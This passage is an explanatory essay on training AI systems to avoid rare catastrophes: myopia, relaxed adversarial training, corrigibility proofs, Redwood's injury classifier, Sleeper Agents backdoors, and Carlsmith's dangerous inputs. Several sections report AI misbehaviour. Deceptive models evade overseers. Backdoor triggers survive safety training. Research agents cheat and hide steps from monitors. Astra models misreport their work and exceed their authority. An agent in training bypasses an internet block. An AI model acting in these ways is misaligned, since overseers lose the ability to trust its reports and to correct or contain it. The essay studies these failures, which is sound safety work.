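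To check for myopia, an overseer has to establish what standard the model uses to choose its output, which Hubinger hopes is easier than finding a hidden plan. He also thinks a myopic model might be more useful, because a non-myopic one might simplify its answers to make the human who consults it easier to predict.

The drawback is greatest in long projects. The benefit of a geological survey may appear only a year later, when the foundations don't crack, and a model that judges each step separately has no reason of its own to recommend one. Developers can let the model optimize for a whole episode, such as one project, but Hubinger expects that kind of myopia to be much harder to verify because it is a less natural way for a model to behave.

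Myopia may also fail to rule out catastrophe, because the standard a myopic model follows can itself be harmful. A model that writes whatever a certain engineer would write will produce sabotage if that engineer is a saboteur, even though the model has no plan of its own. A myopic model may also build another system that does plan ahead, which is the problem of forwarding a guarantee to the systems a model builds.

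### Relaxed adversarial training in the 11 proposals

Hubinger includes relaxed adversarial training in five of the 11 proposals. In each of the five, training also lowers the chance of catastrophe as estimated by Amp(M), the human assisted by the model. The proposals differ in how they make the model useful, which affects whether myopia can be the property to enforce.

In imitative amplification, M learns to copy the answers of Amp(M). In the limit, it copies a large tree of humans who consult one another. Because this standard is fixed, it suits a myopic model. Approval-based amplification rewards M for each answer that Amp(M) approves of, which is also compatible with myopia because the reward covers one step. But M can win approval by fooling the human. If Amp(M) inspects M's internals before approving, M may also learn to make those internals harder to read.

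Recursive reward modelling learns a reward from human feedback, then trains the model M to maximise it. An earlier version of M helps the human give feedback. The reward can cover long tasks, which makes the method more capable, but M may then be myopic only per episode. Hubinger says that if per-episode myopia can't be verified, researchers may need to find another property that rules out deception.

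The fourth proposal adds a reinforcement-learning reward to imitation. M gets more reward when the human who consults it does well in some environment, such as a game. This may teach M to explain itself clearly, which would help the overseer, or to manipulate the human. The reward also pushes M away from myopia.

In the fifth, developers train a separate agent by reinforcement learning and train M to help a human predict what that agent does. They then discard the agent and deploy only M. M's objective stays myopic because M is rewarded only for predictions. However, M has to predict an agent that plans ahead without becoming such an agent itself, and the separate agent could do damage before the developers discard it.

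The other six proposals rely on transparency tools or occasional inspection, in some cases with a narrower kind of system. The closest comparison is imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, in which Amp(M) inspects M from time to time but M never trains on the result. If M becomes deceptive between inspections, the overseer has to detect a model that is already hiding its deception. Relaxed adversarial training could steer M away from deception throughout training, but it also makes M more likely to pass the check. Hubinger's concern is that M may learn to pass without having the property being checked, and become harder to understand in the process.

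### Safe, acceptable and apparently acceptable

Hubinger later dealt with these problems more formally in a research agenda on acceptability verification, most of which he wrote around 2020. The agenda uses three predicates, or yes-or-no statements, about a model M. S(M) means that M avoids a particular disaster, such as deception. A(M) means that M has the property the developers chose, such as myopia. O(M) means that the overseer believes M has that property.

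As in Christiano's version, good average behaviour is left to ordinary training. The three predicates give eight possible combinations:

| S: avoids disaster | A: has the property | O: overseer believes it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The model developers want |
| yes | yes | no | Harmless, but the overseer rejects it |
| yes | no | no | Harmless, but the property excludes it |
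| yes | no | yes | Must not exist: the overseer misjudged a harmless model |
| no | yes | yes | Must not exist: the property was too weak |
| no | yes | no | Must not exist: the property was too weak |
| no | no | no | Catastrophic, and the overseer can tell |
| no | no | yes | Catastrophic, and the overseer is fooled |

In the fifth row, the model is catastrophic but has the chosen property, and the overseer recognises that it has the property. For example, if the developers chose "never reveals the administrator's password", an assistant could keep the password secret, convince a perfect overseer that it always would, and still sabotage a power station. Better transparency tools would not help, because the overseer judged the property correctly and the mistake was the developers' choice of property.

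Hubinger's basic acceptability condition therefore requires every acceptable model to avoid disaster, or A(M) → S(M), which rules out the fifth and sixth rows. His basic oversight condition requires that any harmless model that looks acceptable to the overseer is acceptable, so S(M) and O(M) together imply A(M). This rules out the fourth row. The condition doesn't require the overseer to judge catastrophic models correctly, because Hubinger doesn't want to rely on an overseer that a deceptive model can't trick. Neither condition rules out the last row, so training must never reach it.

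### Keeping training away from deceptive models

Hubinger's next conditions concern the path that training takes. The two harmless rows with a "no" for O form a buffer zone. The buffer condition requires training to pass through this zone before it can get from a model the developers want to a catastrophic one. If the overseer can't inspect the model at every step, the zone has to be wide enough that training can't cross it between inspections. The oversight gradient condition requires training to always move the model away from catastrophe within the zone. Training also has to start from a safe model.

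A variation on the grid agent shows what a buffer could look like. Suppose the agent values a visit to B at 1 in the current run, γ in the next run, γ² in the one after that, and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. Going straight to B earns 1, after which the developers change the agent's goal. Pretending for two runs and then going to B three times earns γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, which exceeds 1 only if γ is greater than about 0.68. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic. An agent with γ = 0.3 is not myopic but still has no reason to deceive, so it belongs in the buffer. If the overseer can read γ, training can push it back towards 0 long before it reaches 0.68.

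This is an argument for checking for myopia instead of deception. If the chosen property were "not deceptive", every agent below 0.68 would be acceptable. The overseer might first notice a problem at 0.69, when the agent already has a reason to hide it. Training on the overseer's verdict could then make the agent better at hiding, though from outside it would look as if training had fixed the problem.

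A wide buffer excludes harmless models that developers could otherwise use. For example, an agent with γ = 0.3 might be much better at engineering than one with γ = 0, and excluding it would give up that advantage. Hubinger's performance condition is that the best model developers may use must not be much worse than the best harmless one. He also requires that the check not slow training down too much.

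The requirement that a model start out safe has become more important as developers have begun building assistants by fine-tuning networks pretrained on huge amounts of text. Hubinger expects a randomly initialised network to be safe because a model has to understand its training process to deceive, but he recognised that fine-tuning might begin from an unsafe model. The pretraining text may well describe how developers train and test AI systems. The checks would then have to begin during pretraining, when the network may not yet have goals for an overseer to examine.

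### Teaching a model to look acceptable

A commenter raised the most direct objection to training on the overseer's verdict, arguing that if training would otherwise produce a misaligned model, rewarding it for seeming acceptable may just make its faults harder to detect. The commenter described this as training the model to be deceptively aligned. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

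Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the predicate has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model isn't trying to trick anyone, so developers would face only ordinary overfitting, in which gradient descent finds a model that scores well on the test without having the property the test is meant to measure. He thought overfitting was solvable, especially with a property as easy to verify as myopia.

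The reply does remove an intelligent opponent from early training, but gradient descent can find a flaw in a test without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers train 1,000 models without using the test, and 100 are myopic. The test passes all of these and 1% of the other 900, so 109 models pass, and about 92% of those are myopic. Now suppose the developers train the 891 that failed until they pass. If two-thirds become myopic and the rest learn only to look myopic, there are 694 myopic models instead of 100, but all 1,000 now pass, so only about 69% of the models that pass are myopic.

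Training on the test could therefore be worthwhile if myopic models are otherwise very rare, but harmful if developers can discard nine models for each one they keep. Reserving some tests for inspection would preserve part of the evidence.

Models that merely look myopic pose a more serious difficulty. They are harmless at first, as Hubinger's reply assumes, but they fall in the fourth row of the table, which his basic oversight condition says must be empty. Suppose the grid agent has γ = 0.3 and training has taught it to give a reading of 0. If later training on long tasks raises γ to 0.7, the reading can stay at 0, and the agent becomes deceptive without triggering an alarm. Ordinary overfitting can thus remove the buffer before there is any deception to detect. The reply holds only if the test stays accurate while training optimises against it, which Hubinger hoped for but did not show.

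### Proving safety against a model of the world

Another approach is to state the property mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a device that doses insulin, the specification might limit how often a patient's blood sugar falls below a dangerous level, and the world model would describe how the body responds to each dose.

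Specifying the disaster directly has an important advantage over requiring myopia. Myopia is a property of how a model works, so someone still has to argue that it prevents disaster. A proof that the system meets the specification may also hold without anyone knowing the model's goals, provided the proof covers everything the system can do.

The difficulty then lies in the world model and the specification. If the world model omits a drug that makes insulin more potent, the proof is still valid, but the patient may die. For a narrow device, people can fix such omissions by testing the model of the body. A general assistant can affect almost anything, so the world model would have to cover how people react to its advice. In 2018 Christiano considered the lack of a specification a worse obstacle than the difficulty of the proof, and for general assistants it probably still is.

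### How costly it is to agree on many values

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, supports a different choice in two papers. Nayebi argues that aligning a system to all human values is intractable, but that corrigibility is a small enough target for guarantees to be possible. The first paper appeared in the main proceedings of AAAI 2026, and the second, on corrigibility, appeared at one of the conference's workshops.

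*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, human or artificial, about M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every one of D possible states of the world. The agents begin with different beliefs and exchange messages. They agree if, for each objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. All agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and report honestly.

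Even so, Nayebi proves that there are objectives and starting beliefs for which any method must exchange at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. For one human, one AI system, 1,000 values and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,000 × 4 × 6.6, or roughly 27,000 bits if we ignore constant factors. That is about a page of text, so a thousand values aren't intractable by this measure. The bound becomes enormous only if the number of objectives does, for example if people need a separate objective for every state of the world. With 100 yes-or-no facts there would be 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Whether human values are like that is an empirical question that the theorem does not settle.

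For one natural class of methods, the bound also depends on D and is on the order of M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs start. Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds for such ideal agents, within on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

A commenter objected that a language model may already absorb most of what there is to know about human values from its training text (perhaps 10¹⁵ bits), and would then need only a short pointer to them. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the model gets the bits. The commenter agreed but added that some bits are much easier to get than others.

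Choosing corrigibility reduces M to a handful, but it doesn't reduce D. A system has to stay corrigible in every state, but Nayebi concludes that, for agents with limited computing power, finite samples systematically miss rare states with high losses. Acceptability was meant to solve this problem. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety, which requires knowing which ones they are.

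### A corrigible agent on paper

The corrigibility paper studies an off-switch game. In each round the assistant sees part of the situation and may send a message. It then acts, proposes an action and waits, or switches itself off. If it waits, a human either approves the action or switches the assistant off. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where:

- U₁ is +1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off.
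- U₂ is a penalty for any change in the expected chance that the off-switch works.
- U₃ is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ is a penalty for changing other things people may need later, such as the power supply.
- U₅ is success at the ordinary task, between −B and B.

The weights decrease in steps large enough that no gain on a lower term can make up for a violation of a higher one. Suppose B = 1, the smallest penalty for an irreversible action is 0.5, and the weights are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1. An assistant that acts without waiting loses 80 on U₁. It gains nothing on U₂, since waiting should leave the switch as it was, and it can gain at most 40 + 10 + 2 = 52 on the other terms. The assistant therefore scores at least 28 points higher by waiting.

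Nayebi proves that with suitable weights every optimal assistant waits, leaves its off switch alone, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and only then pursues its task. The result isn't surprising, since the designer rewards the assistant for exactly this, but it shows how large the weights must be. Nayebi also proves that such an assistant does no harm on average, assuming that shutting down at the start is harmless on average and that the human always switches the assistant off when the evidence favours doing so. The second assumption may fail if, for example, the human understands a chemical plant less well than the assistant does.

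The guarantee also takes a lot of human time to use, because the assistant must wait for approval before every action. Christiano's 2016 work on catastrophes started from the fact that nobody has time to review every action. The list of terms may have gaps too. One reader asked where "don't kill all the humans" fit in the list, since dead people can't correct anything. Nayebi answered that it could be one of the things U₄ protects, and the reader thought it belonged higher in the list.

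Nayebi describes this as the first implementable framework with guarantees over several steps for an agent that sees only part of the situation. Those qualifications matter because Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had already proved that a safety layer could make very capable utility-maximising agents corrigible. Holtman's proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", and he warned that hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

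### What the guarantees assume about a trained network

A real assistant would have to learn its utilities, so Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. In one round, the chance of a violation is at most C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). Here ε_ctrl is how far the assistant falls short of the best possible policy, and ε_model is the error in the learned utility. C depends on the safety margins between the weights and is about 0.4 in the example. For this bound to keep the chance of a violation below 1%, even an assistant that plans perfectly needs a learned utility accurate to about 0.006, on a scale from −101 to 61.

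This accuracy must hold for every possible history. The paper's summary describes learning each term to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. A learned term that is wrong by 1 in one case out of a million, and exact in the rest, has a mean-squared error of one in a million but a largest error of 1. The theorem therefore assumes a worst-case guarantee about a learned function, which developers don't have.

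The result for many rounds is much weaker. The assistant adds up its utility over all rounds, multiplying each later round's utility by a further factor of γ. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by B. The smallest margin is always less than α₄, and W is more than 4α₄ because it includes α₄ and three larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which means γ < 1/9, so the guarantee covers only agents that care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one.

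Larger weights don't help, because W grows with them. Nayebi explained in an online discussion that the safety terms test a single step and need no forecast. But the formula adds them up over time, so an agent that cared about the future might commit one violation now to avoid several later. Judging the safety terms only for the current step would remove the problem, but it would make myopia part of the definition of corrigibility.

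The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds T, through the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹. With γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 435 million after ten rounds, so the bound is useless unless the errors are almost zero. Another part of the theorem limits the chance that people gradually lose control even if the assistant commits no violation. With loss of control measured from 0 to 1, the chance of reaching a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T), which is 95% for complete loss of control over ten rounds. These are only upper limits and a real assistant might do far better, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

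Nayebi also considers checking an agent that someone has tampered with. No program can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility, since that would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. For a limited number of steps, Nayebi claims that a fast randomised check can verify that the chance of a violation is exactly zero. This is hard to accept as stated, because an agent could guess the solution to a hard puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its chance of misbehaving is zero only if the puzzle has no solution, so the check would quickly settle whether any such puzzle can be solved, which few computer scientists think is possible. A check based on sampled runs can find common violations, but it would miss this agent, just as it would miss a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

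Nayebi suggests ways to estimate each term in current language models, such as the probability that the model assigns to stopping for U₁ and tests of factual accuracy for U₃, but does not report training an assistant this way. A trained network may also fail to maximise the utility its developers wrote down. The theorems can represent this as a large ε_ctrl, since a model that pursues another goal falls short of the best policy. But a deceptive model would have a small ε_ctrl throughout training and a large one in deployment, and nobody could measure the deployment value beforehand without knowing what the model would do.

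## 2022 to 2026: Adversarial training with real inputs

The first large attempt to train away rare catastrophes in a language model used unrelaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary has to produce an actual input. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, applied it to continuing a story without injuring any character. The team originally hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described a character being injured.

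### Building the filter

A generator fine-tuned on fan fiction proposed the next sentence of a story, and the classifier estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury. The system discarded any sentence whose estimate was above a threshold and drew another, so only the classifier had to withstand attack.

Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. Contractors labelled about 10% of them injurious. When a contractor was unsure, the team counted the snippet as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

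Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand and watched the classifier's score change as they edited. They could submit a snippet once the score fell below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and contractors labelled whether each paraphrase that got past the classifier was injurious. This was much faster than writing new attacks and added 12,514 examples, though only 21% of them were injurious.

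In the third round, contractors used a tool to edit injurious snippets. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, and clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractors had to choose replacements that fooled the classifier but still left somebody hurt. This round produced another 4,904 examples.

The team relied on people because no program could reliably judge whether an attack had worked. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview by Daniel Filan, Ziegler explained that an automatic attack can alter a sentence until the classifier accepts it, but someone still has to check that the sentence describes an injury. A model that could do this check reliably would make a better filter. He also doubted that a model with roughly the same knowledge as the classifier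 could reliably find the classifier's mistakes. Hubinger's scheme has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the overseer must know something about the model that training has not already used.

### Where the reliability came from

A filter that rejects everything lets no injuries through, so the team limited how much the filter could reduce quality. Contractors compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, and a 50% preference rate for the filtered ones meant no loss of quality. The team chose the strictest threshold at which the rate was still above 48%, allowing for statistical error. The resulting thresholds were around 0.2%, so the system discarded any sentence to which the classifier gave a higher probability of containing an injury. It discarded 50–60% of the sentences the generator proposed.

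The team then tested the classifiers on 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 of which were injurious. It also timed contractors as they looked for new failures.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference for filtered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure, without it | 20 | 44 |

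As the first row shows, the filter was already very reliable before any adversarial training. It let through two injuries in about 100,000 snippets, or 0.002%, compared with 2.4% without filtering. Nearly all of that improvement came from the strict threshold. This is some evidence for Christiano's hope that a model can avoid disaster by a wide margin without doing its job much worse.

Stories are a favourable case, however. Filan pointed out that a story can continue in many acceptable ways, whereas a player who wants to win at Go has to choose from a narrow set of moves. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that developers could not be this conservative on a task like Go without losing significant performance.

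The test was also too small to show whether adversarial training had made the classifier more reliable on ordinary text. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about one in 10,000 to one in 340. Of the four classifiers the team compared, one missed three injuries and the others missed two each, a difference too small to rank them reliably. Measuring very low failure rates by random sampling takes a very large number of labels, which is one reason researchers later tried to estimate them in other ways.

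The miss rate also understates how often the whole system fails, because some stories give the classifier many chances to make a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it misses one injury in 1,000 and accepts 75% of harmless sentences. If 2.4% of the generator's continuations for a story are injurious, the chance that the accepted one is injurious is about 0.003%. In a battle scene where 95% of the continuations are injurious, the system keeps drawing until the classifier accepts one, and the chance that it is injurious is 0.00095/(0.00095 + 0.0375), or about 2.5%. With the same classifier, the system fails about 750 times as often on the battle scene. The team noticed this late and reweighted its data to account for it.

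After the three rounds of adversarial training, contractors took about twice as long to find a failure, with or without the tool. Attacks that had worked on earlier classifiers often failed on the final one, while attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The remaining weaknesses were therefore mostly old ones that training had not fixed, and training did not seem to have introduced many new ones.

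Ziegler connected the two measures to two ways a deceptive model might defect. The miss rate on ordinary text roughly corresponds to defecting at random, and the attack time roughly corresponds to waiting for an obvious change in the inputs. Adversarial training did not measurably improve the miss rate, but it doubled the attack time. A contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from about 37.

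### Redwood's second thoughts

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". A few months after publishing the study, the team wrote in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had fallen well short of its target and regretted the positive tone of its original announcement.

The study had reported that the failures left after adversarial training seemed milder. The worst in a sample of ten failures against the final classifier had a dead character see her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he had died. But the sample came from contractors who were trying to get the lowest possible score, which is easiest to do by writing something on the borderline of injury. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes looking for blatant failures with the same tool and produced a continuation that began "His eyes exploded,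 and he died instantly". The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, so the filter would have let it through.

The classifier had also failed to learn much from the attacks. With a 50% threshold instead of the strict one, it would have labeled over 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites harmless, though most were injurious. The team attributed this partly to the model's size of 304 million parameters, which was small even in 2022.

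Redwood Research also suspected that much of the increase in attack time came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. For example, if contractors often hide injuries behind odd synonyms, a classifier can learn to flag odd synonyms. Contractors then take longer to find a failure, even though the classifier is no better at catching injuries described in plain words. The team had retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, and thought that frequent retraining would have made each trick stop working and pushed contractors towards text that looked like ordinary stories.

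These results show that a longer attack time is weak evidence of safety. Attack time can rise because the model has fewer failures or because the inputs that still cause failures are unlike those the adversary has learned to write. As the team said, the results don't show that adversarial training can't work, since better training choices might have changed them.

The task was also a problem because the classifier could let an injury through just by misunderstanding the sentence. In Christiano's terms this is a benign failure, and a larger model would probably make fewer of them without anyone learning much about alignment. The team worried about catastrophes that require skill, such as hacking into a data centre and feeding its operators false readings. A model is very unlikely to do that by mistake, and a capable one with the right incentives should easily avoid it. The team suggested counting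 only vividly described injuries as failures and training the generator itself, so that a weak generator would almost never fail and a strong one would fail only by using what it knew about describing injuries.

Ziegler also wished the team had defined catastrophe narrowly and trained against a wider category around it. The experiment used the wide category for both training and testing, which left no margin between what the classifier learned to avoid and what counted as a failure. The team moved on to simple tasks in which a program could recognise a failure, and asked, among other things, whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training worked.

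*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, draws the more general conclusion that language models remain exploitable after a lot of adversarial training, and cites the injury classifier as evidence. Its other evidence includes KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against it. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit, because they are built to withstand an opponent.

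They worried less about the system that people use than about the helper systems that train and check it, because the main system may learn to exploit a helper's weaknesses. This concern applies to Amp(M), which serves as both adversary and judge in Hubinger's scheme. They rated amplification by imitation as a medium risk, since a model that questions copies of itself has little incentive to trick them but is well placed to do so.

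Their standard of success was close to acceptability. They would call robustness solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if a swindler could still trick it into giving away an extra 10% in a trade. They subjectively estimated a 20% chance of reaching even this standard before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance of never reaching it.

### Backdoors that survive training

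In January 2024 Hubinger and a larger group published "Sleeper Agents", an experiment on models that, unlike the injury classifier, had deliberately been given hidden malicious behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the models behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in their input, and then pursued a malicious objective. This behaviour could survive standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they appeared safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

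For example, suppose an engineering assistant sabotages any design for a plant in one particular town, and at first also sabotages designs for towns with similar names. An adversary that doesn't know the trigger tries many place names and finds some of the similar ones. The developers then train the assistant to behave well on those. Gradient descent can reduce the loss by removing the sabotage altogether or by narrowing the trigger to the exact name. Both changes reduce the loss equally on the inputs the adversary found, because it never tried the real name.

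After such training, the adversary needs much longer to find a failure, so the assistant is more robust by the measure that Ziegler and colleagues used. But it still behaves the same way in the one case that matters. This is a milder version of Christiano's RSA-2048 example, because anyone could type the text that triggers the failure. Ordinary adversarial training can still miss it.

The experiment shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a hidden trigger. It doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such triggers, since the researchers installed these on purpose. A relaxed adversary would have had an advantage because it could submit "an input that contains this model's trigger" without guessing the text. But it would first have to learn from the model's internals that a trigger existed.

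### Failures that benchmarks can measure

By 2026, AI agents could do much of the work of designing safety training, at least for failures that people already knew how to test for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small language models, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

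For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It then tried again with access to the other agents' results. The agents knew the names of three to five benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and they did not know that another benchmark was held in reserve. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluation disqualified any method that significantly reduced the target's general ability.

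On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If training raised a model from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1, the method scored (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 75%. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these scores across the benchmarks. Scores of 90%, 90% and 0% have a geometric mean of zero, whereas their ordinary average is 60%. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark. The jailbreak benchmarks used three different kinds of attack, so a method that blocked only one would get an overall score of zero.

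On all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the failures in almost all of an automated auditor's open-ended conversations. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Similarly, Redwood's training on a few contractors' tricks had protected the classifier mainly against those tricks.

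Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans had addressed. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test or revise their ideas and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

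Monitors found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The researchers excluded these runs, but any cheating the monitors missed would still be in the results.

These are substantial improvements in average behaviour, but acceptability requires that a model never behave unacceptably. If a model complies with 40% of harmful requests and a method closes three quarters of the gap to zero, it still complies with 10%. That would be a welcome improvement in a chatbot, but useless as assurance against a single irreversible act. The researchers chose these ten failures partly because public benchmarks exist to test whether a fix worked, but no benchmark exists for the rare situations in which a deceptive model would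 defect.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that there are limits to what automated researchers can be trusted with, because many tasks in alignment research are vague and hard to check. Even if no agent sabotages the research, it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. A judgement that a model will never defect is hard to check in this way, since a wrong judgement looks the same as a right one until the model defects.

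### The Astra models

The models that OpenAI tested in September 2026 show that one model can be more robust to attack than another yet behave worse without an attacker. OpenAI reported that new training techniques had made its GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. It based this on its own tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it depends on) in simulations.

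The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of failure. A jailbreak succeeds when an outsider talks the model into something it would normally refuse, whereas in the simulations the model exceeded its authority on its own. In Christiano's terms, the first is a benign failure and the second is closer to a malign one. Training on jailbreaks gives the model examples of the first kind, and there is no obvious reason such training would prevent the second.

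OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

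Jain also described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became hard, but Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably avoided unauthorised actions. This is in tension with Christiano's second condition, that requiring acceptable behaviour should not make the problem much harder. However, staying in scope is demanding, because an agent meets the limits of its authority many times a day, and whether to ask or carry on is often a close call. Christiano hoped only that models could easily avoid the far rarer act of breaking free from correction. The public accounts give no failure rates, so it is unclear how much of the problem involved close calls.

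Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and continue reinforcement learning on it for later versions. The next round of tests will be more informative if OpenAI keeps the test that exposed the deception for checking instead of training directly on it. Even so, repeating the cycle until a model passes selects for models that happen to beat the test, though more slowly than training on it would.

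### Inputs that nobody can safely try

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that a search over real inputs must leave out the most important ones, those that give an AI system a real opportunity to escape human control. He calls these inputs dangerous. For example, an engineering assistant that controls a simulated valve can do no harm, but one with the passwords to its own servers may be able to copy itself beyond its operators' reach, and its developers rely on it to decline. If they test this by giving it the passwords and it doesn't decline, they can't correct the mistake. They must therefore train and test the system on safe inputs, and it must then behave safely on dangerous ones the first time. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

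This adds a second reason why an adversary may be unable to use an input. Christiano was concerned with inputs that nobody can produce, and Carlsmith includes one of these, the factors of RSA-2048, among the things developers can't show a model. The passwords are easy to produce, but a model that failed a test with them would cause a real disaster.

Carlsmith also expects safe inputs to become scarcer as systems become more capable. An ordinary network that is safe for testing a model that can't hack may be unsafe for testing one that hacks very well. Two incidents in 2026 support this. Asianet Newsable reports that during a cybersecurity test that summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after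 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In both cases the developers had believed that the setting was contained, though neither incident was a loss of control of the kind Carlsmith fears.

One answer is to fake the dangerous input, for example by giving the assistant passwords that only appear to work. Carlsmith considers this useful but does not think developers can count on it. A model that is cleverer than its testers may notice the deception and wait for a real opportunity. Some situations, such as a world with far more advanced technology, may also be much easier to recognise as fake than to fake convincingly. A model that behaves well on faked inputs may therefore be safe, or it may have realised that it was being tested.

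Carlsmith is not entirely pessimistic, because a system only needs to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. People already predict how others would act in situations they have never faced. Carlsmith is confident, for example, that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him if he had the chance, although Bob has never had one. Developers can also practise making such predictions about a model. Suppose a model must never press a certain button, and it will one day talk to Miami Dolphins fans, whom it has never met in training. The developers can withhold fans of other football teams from training too, then see whether the model leaves the button alone when it meets them. If it does so for several teams, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

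That inference fails if the model is trying to mislead them, because it would then leave the button alone with every group that might be a test. Carlsmith therefore treats preventing deception as a separate step that must come before relying on generalisation, and he thinks it is conceptually the hardest. He doubts that behavioural tests alone can rule out deception in a sufficiently advanced model that understands its situation. If developers do rule it out, they still have to predict how a cooperative system will behave in new conditions, which is a more ordinary scientific problem. It may still be very hard, because having real power for the first time could differ from every change the developers were able to study.

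Hubinger's 2019 programme addresses the danger of testing by having the adversary describe the situation with the passwords, and nobody has to create it. The overseer's prediction then replaces the test, so developers need to know whether its predictions are right. They can check this on safe inputs. For example, the overseer might predict the model's behaviour in 1,000 described situations, and the developers might then create those situations and find that 990 of the predictions were right. They can't do this for dangerous situations, where a deceptive model would behave differently. The overseer's accuracy must therefore generalise from safe cases to dangerous ones without mistakes.

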